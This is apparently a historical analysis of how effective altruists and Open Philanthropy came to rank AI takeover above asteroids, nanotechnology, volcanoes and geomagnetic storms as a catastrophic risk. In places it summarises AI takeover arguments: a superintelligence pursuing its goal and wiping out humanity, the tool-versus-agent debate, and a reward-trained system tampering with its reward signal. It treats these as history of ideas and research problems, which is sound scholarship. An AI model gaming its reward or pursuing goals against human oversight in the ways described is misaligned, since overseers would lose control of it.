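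Most of today's planetary defence budget is for one spacecraft, the NEO Surveyor telescope, and the budget follows its construction schedule. The telescope was already being built before 2024 YR4, so the asteroid does not explain the increase. NASA was still assembling the telescope in October (NASA, 2026), and the American Geophysical Union's newsletter reports that a congressional committee has proposed another $283.7 million for 2027 to keep the launch on time (AGU, 2026). Under NASA's 2025 plan, spending on planetary defence would then drop to $81 million in 2028, which is still more than twenty times the 2009 figure.

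### How counting shrank the risk

While the budget was still small, the original search succeeded. By September 2011 astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981 near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km wide, or 93%, and none of the 911 will hit the Earth in the next few centuries. In 2014 Alexander Berger, in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, used this result when comparing risks for Open Philanthropy. The starting point was a National Research Council estimate that an impact big enough for a "possible global catastrophe" happens about once in 700,000 years. (The RAND study's rate of once in 10 million years is for objects about 3 km wide.) Over a century the chance is

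100 × 1/700,000 = 1/7,000

Only the 7% of large asteroids that astronomers have not found can still surprise anyone. If those are as likely to hit as the others were before anyone tracked them, the remaining chance is

0.07 × 1/7,000 = 1/100,000

Berger thought comets, which are harder to detect, might add about the same amount of risk. The original chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs was only one in a million per century, and NASA believes it has found every near-Earth asteroid of that size.

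The expected number of deaths per year fell too. Researchers first cut it from 3,000 to about 1,000 because they had revised their estimates of how many large asteroids exist and how big one must be to cause global harm. Asteroid discoveries then reduced it to 91 by 2010.

Through the search, astronomers learned where each of the 911 objects is going, whereas before they had only an average risk. The discoveries did not change any asteroid's path, and none of the 911 was ever going to hit the Earth this century. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021), a report from an Oxford institute close to effective altruism, therefore describes the achievement as a much better estimate of the risk. If one of the 911 had been on a collision course, the estimated risk would have risen sharply towards certainty, and governments would have had time to act.

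The remaining work mainly concerns smaller objects. Beard and colleagues estimate that there are about 25,000 near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres wide, and Dreier reports that astronomers had found only 40% of them by January 2019. One hits the Earth about every 20,000 years and could devastate a region. That risk is a good reason for a government to look for them, but it has little to do with the survival of civilisation.

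### Why effective altruists moved on

Progress on the asteroid threat lowered its score on two of the three tests that effective altruists use. The scale of the remaining problem fell about fourteenfold, from 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 100,000. The problem also became less neglected. An extra $1 million would have raised NASA's spending on it by 27% in 2009, 2.5% in 2014 and 0.3% in 2024. Berger called the cause more "crowded" than others, but apparently also more tractable.

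We would expect this response to evidence and spending from reasoned comparison, so the case supports that explanation, but only modestly. Bostrom had already ranked asteroids tenth in 2002, so they could not drop much further. They would probably have ranked below the leading candidates in 2014 even if nobody had searched the sky. Berger guessed that those candidates, which included AI, might carry a risk of 1% or more over the next 50 to 100 years, at least seventy times the original asteroid risk and a thousand times the risk that remained after the searches.

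The 1% was a judgement about risks that Berger called very difficult to quantify, while the asteroid figure came from counting objects in the sky. Comparing the two is reasonable, since someone choosing between causes has to use the best estimate available for each, but it puts well-measured dangers at a disadvantage. Once astronomers had shown that the asteroid risk was 1 in 100,000, nobody could plausibly argue that it might be 1 in 100. No observation could rule out a high figure for AI in the same way. People who thought the AI risk might be large may have been right, but part of AI's lead over asteroids comes from the lack of data.

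Asteroid work can be good value even if asteroids rank low among catastrophic risks. Tan (2022), in *Shallow Report on Asteroids*, estimated that lobbying governments for asteroid defence would save a year of healthy life for about $74, roughly twice as cost-effective as the top charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Tan, writing for a group that looks for promising causes, had expected asteroid work to achieve very little per dollar, partly because NASA was already paying for missions such as DART. A quick estimate of how well lobbying works could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two. Someone could accept Tan's estimate and still rank AI first if they thought the AI risk was large enough.

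Supervolcanic eruptions are both likelier than large asteroid impacts and more neglected. The RAND study's rate of one eruption every 15,000 years implies a 1 in 150 chance per century, nearly 700 times the remaining asteroid risk. Beard and colleagues put the chance of a smaller, magnitude 7 eruption this century at one in six. The last one, at Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, cooled European summers by 1–2°C, and they argue that a repeat could now do more damage to world food supplies. Yet they find little work on preventing such eruptions or limiting their damage, and ground instruments have monitored only 27% of volcanic eruptions. Berger ranked volcanoes lower because nobody can stop an eruption or reliably predict one. But nobody had a proven way to prevent an AI takeover in 2014 either, so the difference in rank depends heavily on Berger's view that human-made risks are larger than natural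 ones.

### What asteroids had and AI lacked

Volcanoes also help to show that having a policy ready matters most in the agenda-setting account. Eruptions are at least as vivid as asteroid impacts and have killed far more people in recorded history, so memorable events alone do not bring in money. Asteroid scientists could also offer Congress a target to write into law, a percentage to report each year and a machine to build. In Kingdon's terms, they had a policy ready when politics changed. The budget grew little for years at a time and then suddenly doubled, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect.

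The other theories explain less. An availability cascade might account for some of the public interest in 1994 and 1998, but funding grew most when no recent impact was in the news. According to social amplification theory, people react to what an event signals as well as to the harm it does. The Chelyabinsk explosion fits this idea, since nobody died and Congress still held a hearing. Neither theory explains why NASA asked for more money before the explosion.

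AI had nothing comparable before 2022. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, in 2016. These wins were dramatic and showed that machines were improving, but they hurt nobody and were a much less direct warning of AI takeover than a comet hitting Jupiter was of one hitting the Earth. Nor could anyone count the dangerous AI systems still to come and set a deadline for dealing with 90% of them. As Berger understood it in 2014, most AI researchers did not think powerful autonomous systems were a substantial risk, whereas astronomers agreed that large asteroids would eventually hit the Earth.

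Agenda-setting can therefore explain why governments paid for asteroid defence long before they took much interest in AI takeover, but not why effective altruists ranked AI takeover above asteroids. The catalogue and public budget that established asteroids as a policy issue in Washington were reasons for effective altruists to put their own money elsewhere.

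## Molecular nanotechnology: a rival that fell away

Unlike asteroids, molecular nanotechnology had the same advocates as AI. Around 2000, many of the transhumanists who expected superintelligent machines also expected machines the size of bacteria that could build almost anything. They saw dangers in both, and some feared nanotechnology more. AI stayed on their lists of dangers, while nanotechnology mostly dropped off. So a trait they brought to both subjects, such as a taste for speculation, cannot fully explain why AI came first.

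### Assemblers and grey goo

The American engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that would bond atoms into stable patterns and could copy themselves. In a later, more technical version, which he calls atomically precise manufacturing, a factory that might fit on a desk would take in common materials such as carbon and nitrogen compounds. It would build objects from a data file, as a 3D printer does, but would control how individual molecules react.

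The main danger comes from machines that copy themselves. According to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a brief investigation of the field for donors, Drexler calculated in 1992 that such systems could double their stock of equipment in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. At that rate, one kilogram would double fifty times in under six days and reach about 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms, roughly the dry weight of all life on Earth. Real machines would run short of energy and materials long before then, but the calculation helps explain why readers remembered "grey goo", the scenario in which self-replicating machines outcompete living things and consume the planet.

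Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wider audience in April 2000 with his *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy grouped nanotechnology with robotics and genetic engineering because all three might produce things that copy themselves, and he urged scientists to give up the most dangerous research. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of deadly nanomachines, followed in 2002.

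### One audience for both risks

The Extropians were a libertarian group of transhumanists with a magazine and an email list. According to Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism*, the group helped bring together people who had been organising separately around space exploration, nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Bostrom, who was a member, told the list in May 2001 that his paper on human extinction was ready to read. He had just presented it at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler co-founded.

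Nick Bostrom's "Existential Risks" (2002) ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the sudden ways to go extinct. Bostrom thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a defence against it. He expected governments to struggle to control the technology, since it needs no rare isotopes or large plants. Two rival states that had it would also be under more pressure than nuclear powers to build up their arsenals and strike first. He ranked accidental grey goo sixth, because engineers could design machines that depend on a rare chemical or stop working if they mutate.

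The entry on superintelligence was much shorter. Its example was a machine that, asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked.

But Bostrom was already more concerned about AI than its fourth place suggests. The paper also covers existential risks other than extinction, including that a flawed superintelligence might take over or that a few people might use the first superintelligence to rule the world. Bostrom also imagined a human mind, copied onto a computer, that makes itself far more intelligent and then perfects nanotechnology on its own. Anyone who expected superintelligence to come first could therefore treat nanotechnology as one of its tools rather than a separate problem.

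### The 2008 survey

In July 2008 Bostrom's institute, FHI, held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. On the last morning Yudkowsky lectured on AI, followed by Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology on molecular manufacturing. The abstracts of the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference (2008) also include talks on insurance and ecology, so the audience probably extended well beyond transhumanists.

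The organisers circulated an informal survey asking participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives the median answers from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008).

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
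| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes together | Not asked | Not asked | 19% |

Nanotechnology weapons and AI tied as the most likely causes of extinction. The estimates for smaller catastrophes were much higher for nanotechnology than for AI, at 25% versus 10% for a million deaths and 10% versus 5% for a billion.

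AI caught up only in the last column because participants seem to have thought of an AI disaster as all or nothing. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of a million deaths gives a rough idea of how often they expected a disaster to go all the way:

- superintelligent AI: 5% ÷ 10% = 1 in 2
- nanotechnology weapons: 5% ÷ 25% = 1 in 5
- nuclear war: 1% ÷ 30% = 1 in 30
- natural pandemic: 0.05% ÷ 60% = 1 in 1,200

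Dividing one median by another is not strictly valid, since the middle person in one column may not be the middle person in another. But the differences are so large that the pattern is unlikely to result from this method alone. People who cared mainly about extinction therefore had reason to rank AI level with nanotechnology, while those who cared about a million deaths had reason to rank it below nanotechnology, pandemics and nuclear war.

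The survey is weak evidence about the risks themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom do not report how many people answered. They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a blank to mean zero, in which case the true medians would be lower. They warn that the availability heuristic and other biases probably affected the results. Participants had also chosen to spend four days on catastrophes. The survey is more useful as a record of opinion at a gathering that FHI organised, where AI did not yet stand out from nanotechnology.

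### Chemists, academies and government money

Nanotechnology's scientific standing was already poor by then. Its best-known critic, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley, argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to work in the tiny space where atoms react, because they would be made of atoms themselves, and too sticky to let go of what they picked up. In an exchange published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines inside living cells, already bring reactive molecules together without them. Smalley replied that enzymes need water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals.

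Nobody Open Philanthropy interviewed thought the exchange had settled whether the technology is possible, and two scientific reviews did not settle it either. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported seeing no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. Two years later the US National Academy of Sciences covered the subject in four pages. It identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but did not think anyone could use them to predict what future factories would achieve, and it recommended funding experiments.

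Little of the money for experiments went to Drexler's project. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative had a budget of more than $1.5 billion in 2015, but it defined nanotechnology as almost any work on structures between 1 and 100 billionths of a metre across, including carbon nanotubes and other new materials. No research programme aimed specifically at atomically precise manufacturing. Phoenix and Treder (2008) argued in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* that most of what scientists call nanotechnology poses no global danger, and that only molecular manufacturing does. The growth of the nanotechnology industry therefore did not show that molecular manufacturing was getting closer.

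Drexler blamed the slow progress on misunderstandings about what was feasible, which kept researchers from working together. Richard Jones, a physicist at Sheffield, thought the science was simply very hard. Misunderstandings might clear up quickly, so Drexler's explanation left more room for progress to speed up. Nine years later Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, still found the technology at an early stage and much of its literature old and speculative.

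Smalley's attack and both scientific reviews came before the 2008 survey, in which nanotechnology weapons still tied for first place, so participants had evidently not dropped the risk just because eminent scientists dismissed it. The idea of an AI takeover had few eminent supporters in 2008 either, and AI systems were not much closer to superintelligence than chemists were to an assembler. After that, AI systems learned to recognise images, beat champions at Go and write essays, while nobody built an assembler. Companies could also sell each small improvement in AI, whereas a half-working molecular factory is not much use to anyone, so private money flowed into the technology that transhumanists feared.

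If people rank risks by reasoned comparison, a risk should lose rank when the technology behind it stalls. But slow progress mainly lowers the chance of a catastrophe soon, and a risk fifty years away could still be the largest of the century.

### What a donor could do about it

Open Philanthropy looked into nanotechnology because books on global catastrophic risks discussed it and because hardly anyone was funding work on it. Judged by neglectedness alone, it was an excellent cause. In 2013, the Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135 and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194, so an extra million dollars would have more than doubled their combined income.

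Molecular nanotechnology did badly on solvability. Drexler knew of no technical research programme to make the technology safer, whereas MIRI and another charity, the Future of Life Institute, had each published one for AI. Donors could have funded work to help experts agree on whether molecular manufacturing is possible, but agreement might have encouraged people to develop it sooner. Drexler thought large-scale policy research should wait until scientists took the technology more seriously.

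Waiting also looked fairly safe. Drexler and Phoenix thought dangerous capabilities might arrive within a decade if governments or companies invested heavily, while the other three people Open Philanthropy interviewed expected them later. All of them thought a careful observer would see the danger coming, unless a government developed the technology in secret. They worried less about grey goo than about cheap, mass-produced weapons, such as drones, or machines for enriching uranium. Drexler now said that grey goo could not happen by accident, because someone would have to design it.

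The review is a fair but modest example of reasoned comparison. Nick Beckstead, who wrote it, had worked with Drexler at FHI and relied heavily on his views, so any bias probably favoured nanotechnology. Yet Beckstead found little for a donor to do, and Open Philanthropy later built large programmes on AI and pandemics but not on nanotechnology. The investigation was shallow, however. It consisted mainly of conversations with five people, and Beckstead did not examine the technical arguments in detail.

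The case against waiting on AI depended heavily on beliefs specific to AI. Campos and Schiff report that MIRI and FHI thought AI progress would probably accelerate sharply at some point, and that making a very capable system share human values would be extremely hard. If both are true, people who wait for clear signs of danger may have too little time to act. Someone who expected AI to improve gradually and visibly could have treated it much as Beckstead treated nanotechnology, as something to watch.

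Drexler himself gradually moved towards AI. In 2016, by then at FHI, he was still discussing molecular 3D printing with Open Philanthropy, according to the funder's *Dr. Adam Marblestone, MIT Synthetic Neurobiology Group and MIT Media Lab* (2016). In 2019 FHI published his long report on AI, *Reframing Superintelligence*. Departing from MIRI's view, the report argued that advanced AI might well come as a collection of specialised services rather than a single agent with its own goals, which would weaken some of the usual arguments for expecting an AI takeover.

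### Organisations that kept AI in view

MIRI was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up AI development. According to Campos and Schiff, it began working on the dangers of AI in 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligence might harm people or even wipe them out. Bostrom had published that argument in 2002.

FHI opened in the same year. Its early research covered the ethics of human enhancement and threats to survival. FHI also sponsored the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky published many of his essays from 2006. LessWrong grew out of it in 2009. Readers who came for advice on reasoning found AI risk among the examples, which steadily drew new people to the subject. Campos and Schiff note that only a minority of MIRI's and FHI's members had a background in technical AI research.

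A founder effect fits part of this history. MIRI's founder decided early that AI would be the most important technology in history, and the organisation kept that belief even as it reversed its view on whether to hurry AI's development. People who joined later inherited its focus on AI. But the reversal itself was a change of mind about AI's danger, which was awkward for an institute created to speed AI up.

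Nanotechnology also had founders, and both Drexler's book and the Foresight Institute appeared fourteen years before MIRI. Fear of grey goo still did not last as well as fear of AI takeover, so early organisations are not enough to keep a fear alive. One difference is that Foresight's leaders kept promoting the technology and Drexler played down its most frightening scenario, while MIRI made the danger of AI its main work. The founder effect can explain why this difference mattered later, but not why MIRI's staff became alarmed and Foresight's did not.

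### Was it ideology?

Some critics trace the fear of AI to transhumanism. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises their argument that these ideas have roots in eugenics and motivate much of the effort to build human-level AI. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle but accepts that companies such as Microsoft and Google also want profits.

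Gebru and Torres mainly try to explain the race to build AI, but their account extends naturally to the fear of AI. People who hope superintelligence will create a paradise will also see losing control of it as the worst possible disaster.

Transhumanist ideology cannot explain why the fear of AI outlived the fear of nanotechnology, because transhumanists had the same hopes for both technologies. *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) treats cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence side by side, as projects through which transhumanists imagined a future beyond humanity. Coenen (2014) argues that transhumanist ideology also shaped the public debate on nanotechnology. Bell and Taillandier find that Bostrom and his colleagues argued of both dangers that humanity would have no chance to learn from trial and error.

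It does help explain why the two were on the list. Few people outside this group would have ranked a machine nobody had built above nuclear war. Transhumanists took such machines seriously because they already expected technology to remake the world. That expectation made them early to notice any real dangers, but also prone to imagine false ones.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects that the label treats people with different beliefs as if they shared one creed. Many effective altruists accept the argument about AI without being transhumanists. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet Gebru and Torres count both as members of the bundle. Brennan grants that the two men share assumptions that outsiders may miss, such as the belief that nothing about human minds is unique, but these assumptions don't show whether AI will kill us.

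Brennan thinks the disagreement is factual, and that people worry about AI more than climate change if they think it might cause extinction within 30 years, and less if they don't. This goes too far as a general claim, because how much someone values future generations also affects how they compare extinction with a disaster that leaves survivors. Brennan's explanation works better for comparing AI with nanotechnology. Both threatened extinction, so the same ethical assumptions applied to each, and the people who ranked them had to decide which technology someone was likely to build and whether anyone could make it safe.

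## How one large funder came to favour AI, 2012–2016

In 2015 Open Philanthropy looked into molecular nanotechnology and found little for a donor to do. By the following spring it had made AI a major priority. Its staff published their rankings of catastrophic risks during this period, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, then wrote a detailed account of how he had changed his mind. Karnofsky had earlier been a public critic of MIRI, so he did not simply adopt its founders' concerns.

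Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with proven results. In 2011 they announced GiveWell Labs, a branch that could consider any cause and later became Open Philanthropy.

### A critic of MIRI

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, from members of what would become the effective altruism movement. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he said that the dangers of AI deserved serious discussion and regretted that many people laughed at them, but he did not consider MIRI a good place to give money.

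Nick Beckstead, who later wrote Open Philanthropy's nanotechnology review, disagreed in the comments. In some swing states, Beckstead pointed out, one vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet it can still be sensible to vote there. Suppose a donor had the same chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point. The expected cut is

1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

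With about 7 billion people alive, reducing the chance that everyone dies by one in a billion would save seven lives in expectation. Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could achieve that reduction. Karnofsky replied that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but he had no idea whether MIRI's chance of success was one in a billion or far smaller. He called giving money on those terms "Pascal's Mugging", a term from MIRI's own circle for taking a bet because the stakes are huge, even though you cannot estimate the odds.

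Two years later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained at length his objections to MIRI, which then went by that name. In his summary, MIRI argued that within 20 to 100 years someone might build an AI far more intelligent than any human. The AI would pursue whatever goal its designers had given it, and nobody could stop it. Because most possible goals leave no room for what humans value, it would probably wipe out humanity unless its designers took great care. MIRI therefore wanted to work out a theory of "Friendly" goals first.

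Karnofsky doubted that such a theory would help. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent people had checked a supposedly Friendly design, because a small error could be fatal and nobody could test the theory by experiment. He was objecting to MIRI's plan, but his argument made that kind of AI sound more dangerous than MIRI did.

Karnofsky's best-known objection was that MIRI simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent rather than a tool. Both calculate which action would best serve a given aim, but a tool reports the answer, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. Karnofsky argued that nearly all software worked as a tool, so a very intelligent AI could too. He thought such an AI would be much safer than an agent and could even help people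 work out how to build safe agents.

Some of MIRI's supporters answered that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky thought anyone that reckless would also ignore MIRI's safety theory. His reply counted against funding MIRI, but it didn't show that the danger was small. AI companies have since competed to turn their systems into agents, much as those supporters expected.

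Karnofsky also reasoned that if MIRI's enormous claims were sound, it should have won over more impressive people. He doubted its competence too, citing the theft of $118,803 from an organisation with a yearly budget of $541,080. MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, accepted that the complaints were either correct or ones MIRI had not clearly answered in writing.

Even so, Karnofsky considered existential risk a fairly promising area for donors. He offered to read an official reply from MIRI of up to 50,000 words. He also wrote that more impressive achievements or endorsements might change his view, and one of these kinds of evidence later did.

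### Natural and man-made risks in 2014

In June 2014 Berger ranked the catastrophic risks that Open Philanthropy might work on. Biosecurity (pandemics, biological weapons and dangerous research) came first, research into geoengineering (deliberate attempts to cool the planet) second, and AI third. Two arguments had already ruled out most other risks.

One was the argument, which Bostrom also made, that humanity's long survival makes natural hazards less worrying than new technology. Berger put numbers on it. If nature had a 10% chance of wiping humans out in every 10,000 years, their chance of surviving thirty such periods in a row, or 300,000 years, would have been

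0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 4%

The natural risk is therefore probably lower than 10% per 10,000 years, or about 0.1% per century, which is a fairly tight limit. This limit does not rule out a rate a tenth as high, which humans would have had a 74% chance of surviving.

Berger acknowledged that the calculation has a weakness, because only survivors can look back on their record. A species that had survived through great luck would see the same long history. The calculation also covers only extinction. Early humans had no cities, power grids or world trade, so we can learn little from their survival about hazards that could wreck an industrial civilisation.

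The other argument was about how crowded each field already was. American philanthropists spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security, while Berger knew of no other catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions. The existing funding kept nuclear weapons out of the top three, although Berger thought they could do as much harm as the risks that made the list. Biosecurity stayed on the list even though the US government spent roughly $5 billion on it in 2012, because few foundations worked on it and a donor might influence how the government spent its money.

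Berger was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who were not worried about powerful autonomous systems. But Berger had not seen credible researchers justify this lack of concern in a rigorous public assessment, and suggested paying for one even if it proved the majority right.

Karnofsky added a dissenting note to the ranking, saying he considered AI substantially more promising than Berger did. He thought the stakes justified work even at a fairly low chance of success. He wanted to know whether researchers were inactive for good reasons or had neglected the subject, and he guessed that they had neglected it. So he had moved a long way from his 2012 position before the events he later said mattered most.

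### *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out later in 2014. Several public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that making an AI's goals match human values was a real problem. Open Philanthropy had been asking AI researchers for their views since January. It paused these conversations when it learned that the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI, was planning a conference on the subject. Open Philanthropy sent two representatives to the conference, which took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

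An open letter followed, which Open Philanthropy (2015) took as fairly clear evidence that a wide range of experts saw real risks in AI and thought useful research could begin. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to such research. But the letter was broad, and Karnofsky later wrote that he had never taken it as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. A researcher could have signed it out of concern about unreliable software without thinking about AI takeover.

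Biosecurity stayed first in the ranking that followed. AI shared second place with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and projects that would help against several risks at once. The staff now considered AI highly important, but Musk's $10 million gift made them unsure whether the field still needed their money. Berger roughly estimated that the world spent about that much on geoengineering research in a year.

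They decided that it did, and recommended about $1.2 million for the same research programme. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), published that September, raised AI's priority and announced that a contractor was surveying the field. It also admitted that staff had spent too long on the grant and should have made more progress in hiring a biosecurity specialist.

AI rose in the ranking mainly because the staff came to think the problem was larger and saw more they could do about it. Neglectedness does not easily explain the rise, because money and people had already moved into AI safety. Early in 2015 the staff thought the field too small to need a full-time specialist, but by September they saw its growth as a reason to consider hiring one. Both judgements are sensible, since a donor needs people to fund, but together they mean that a field can gain priority for being neglected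 and again as it becomes less neglected.

### Geomagnetic storms: a rival that Open Philanthropy dropped

Geomagnetic storms are natural, but the argument from human survival does not apply to them because they threaten power grids, which early humans did not have. Eruptions on the Sun throw out clouds of magnetized matter. If a cloud hits the Earth, it can disturb the Earth's magnetic field and drive currents through long power lines. The currents may overheat the transformers at each end, which are often the size of a garage or bigger and take months to replace.

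The most alarming estimates came from very few people. John Kappenman, a consultant, believed that a storm of a kind expected every 100 to 200 years could destroy transformers around the world and cause a blackout lasting years. According to Coefficient Giving's *Geomagnetic Storms*, the US Department of Homeland Security noted that Kappenman was the only source of the more extreme damage estimates. Another researcher had put the chance of an extreme storm at 12% per decade. If that were right, the chance over a century would be

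1 − 0.88<sup>10</sup> ≈ 72%

GiveWell asked David Roodman, a consultant who had never heard of the problem, to investigate. In *Geomagnetic Storms* (2015), Roodman judged the 12% figure too high because it was extrapolated from unrepresentative data. But good records went back only 30 to 150 years, which was too short a period to rule out a disastrous storm.

The evidence on what such a storm would do was mixed. A storm in 1989 blacked out most of Québec, yet the power company restored 83% of supply within nine hours. Engineers in Japan, Finland and Canada had run large currents through transformers and found them fairly robust, though the tests did not fully reproduce a storm. But in South Africa, eight transformers slowly deteriorated after a storm in 2003. In *Coming Down to Earth*, Roodman (2015) concluded that research costing millions of dollars might prevent damage worth trillions.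 He also suspected that people who make alarming claims about storms get more attention, which is how an availability cascade would begin.

Open Philanthropy did not follow this up. In September 2015 GiveWell wrote that it might look into funding research on power grids "at some point". The annual plan for 2016 prioritised only two catastrophic risks, AI and biosecurity. Neither document explains why storms were not a priority. Roodman's findings suggest that storm research was neglected and that experiments could make quick progress, so the most likely reason is the scale of the harm. A blackout lasting months could kill a great many people, but the survivors could rebuild the grid.

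The funder also chose different kinds of people to carry out the two investigations. For storms, it chose an outsider with statistical skills and no earlier view. To survey the AI field, it chose Daniel Dewey, who had worked at FHI and the Future of Life Institute and had been a research associate at MIRI. The choice had practical reasons, since few outsiders knew the subject and there was no historical record for a statistician to analyse. Still, someone with no prior stake checked the alarming claims about storms, while the claims about AI had no comparable check.

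### The case for AI in 2016

In April, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that he and Beckstead would spend much of their time on AI and that Dewey would work on it full-time. The plan set a goal of at least $10 million in grants for biosecurity but no target for AI. AI therefore came first in senior staff time, which was scarcer than money, but not yet in planned grants.

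| Date | Biosecurity | AI | Other catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | First | Third, though Karnofsky rates it higher | Geoengineering second |
| Early 2015 | First | Shares second place | Geoengineering and geomagnetic storms share second place |
| September 2015 | Joint top priority | Joint top priority | Possible grid research later |
| April–May 2016 | At least $10 million in grants planned | Largest commitment of senior staff time | No plans to prioritise any |

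In May 2016, Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* introduced the idea of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He was moderately confident that the chance of it arriving within 20 years was at least 10%, and highly confident that it was at least 1%.

Surveys of AI researchers pointed the same way, but Karnofsky gave them little weight because most answers seemed off the cuff. Andrew Ng, a well-known researcher, had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but Karnofsky was not persuaded and could find no systematic argument behind such confidence. Recent progress impressed him more. Between 2010 and 2015, the error rate of the best programs on a standard image-recognition test had fallen from 28.2% to 3.6%, below a trained human's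 5.1%.

Karnofsky relied most on three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they listed the important kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet do and discussed what it would take to achieve them. The list was not especially long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Together, their views implied a chance of at least 10%. Karnofsky wrote that he would have given a much lower figure if the list had been longer or the group more pessimistic about progress.

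The investigation was genuine and could have come out differently. But the three main advisers were close friends whom Karnofsky had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and he admitted that they did not represent the field. Amodei had commented on a draft of the 2012 critique, and Steinhardt had attended the Puerto Rico conference on Open Philanthropy's behalf. Such a small group can easily share a bias, but their estimate has held up well, because progress since 2016 makes 10% look cautious.

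The 10% is the chance of transformative AI, not of a catastrophe. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident was unlikely overall because he expected people to take precautions. If transformative AI had a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, for example, the chance of catastrophe over 20 years would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. He argued that the stakes made even a low probability important, and that no other development seemed as likely to change the world so much in the same period.

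His main doubt had been whether the problem was solvable, because work on a technology decades away could easily be useless. By 2016 he had seen technical problems that researchers could start on immediately, such as how to prevent a system trained with rewards from tampering with its reward signal instead of doing its task. Open Philanthropy had found no comparable research programme for nanotechnology.

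### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* is Karnofsky's account of his views from 2007 to 2016. For years, he thought the most important fact about MIRI was its lack of support from experts. He assumed that the relevant scientists had strong arguments against its claims and weren't bothering to state them. The tool–agent distinction was his best guess at what those arguments were.

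He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues had no concrete reasons to dismiss the subject, but were uninterested in it or avoided it for fear of seeming unserious.

The reaction to *Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind more than anything else. He had skimmed the book before it came out and found its message very similar to MIRI's, only clearer. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it received a good deal of praise, and he found the published criticisms weak. None of the AI researchers he read used his tool–agent argument, and friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference then convinced him that there were no strong unpublished counterarguments.

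Technical progress played a smaller part. As he learned more about machine learning, he came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools and that people might struggle to see how such systems reached their decisions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, six months after AI had become a joint top priority, so that victory cannot have started the change.

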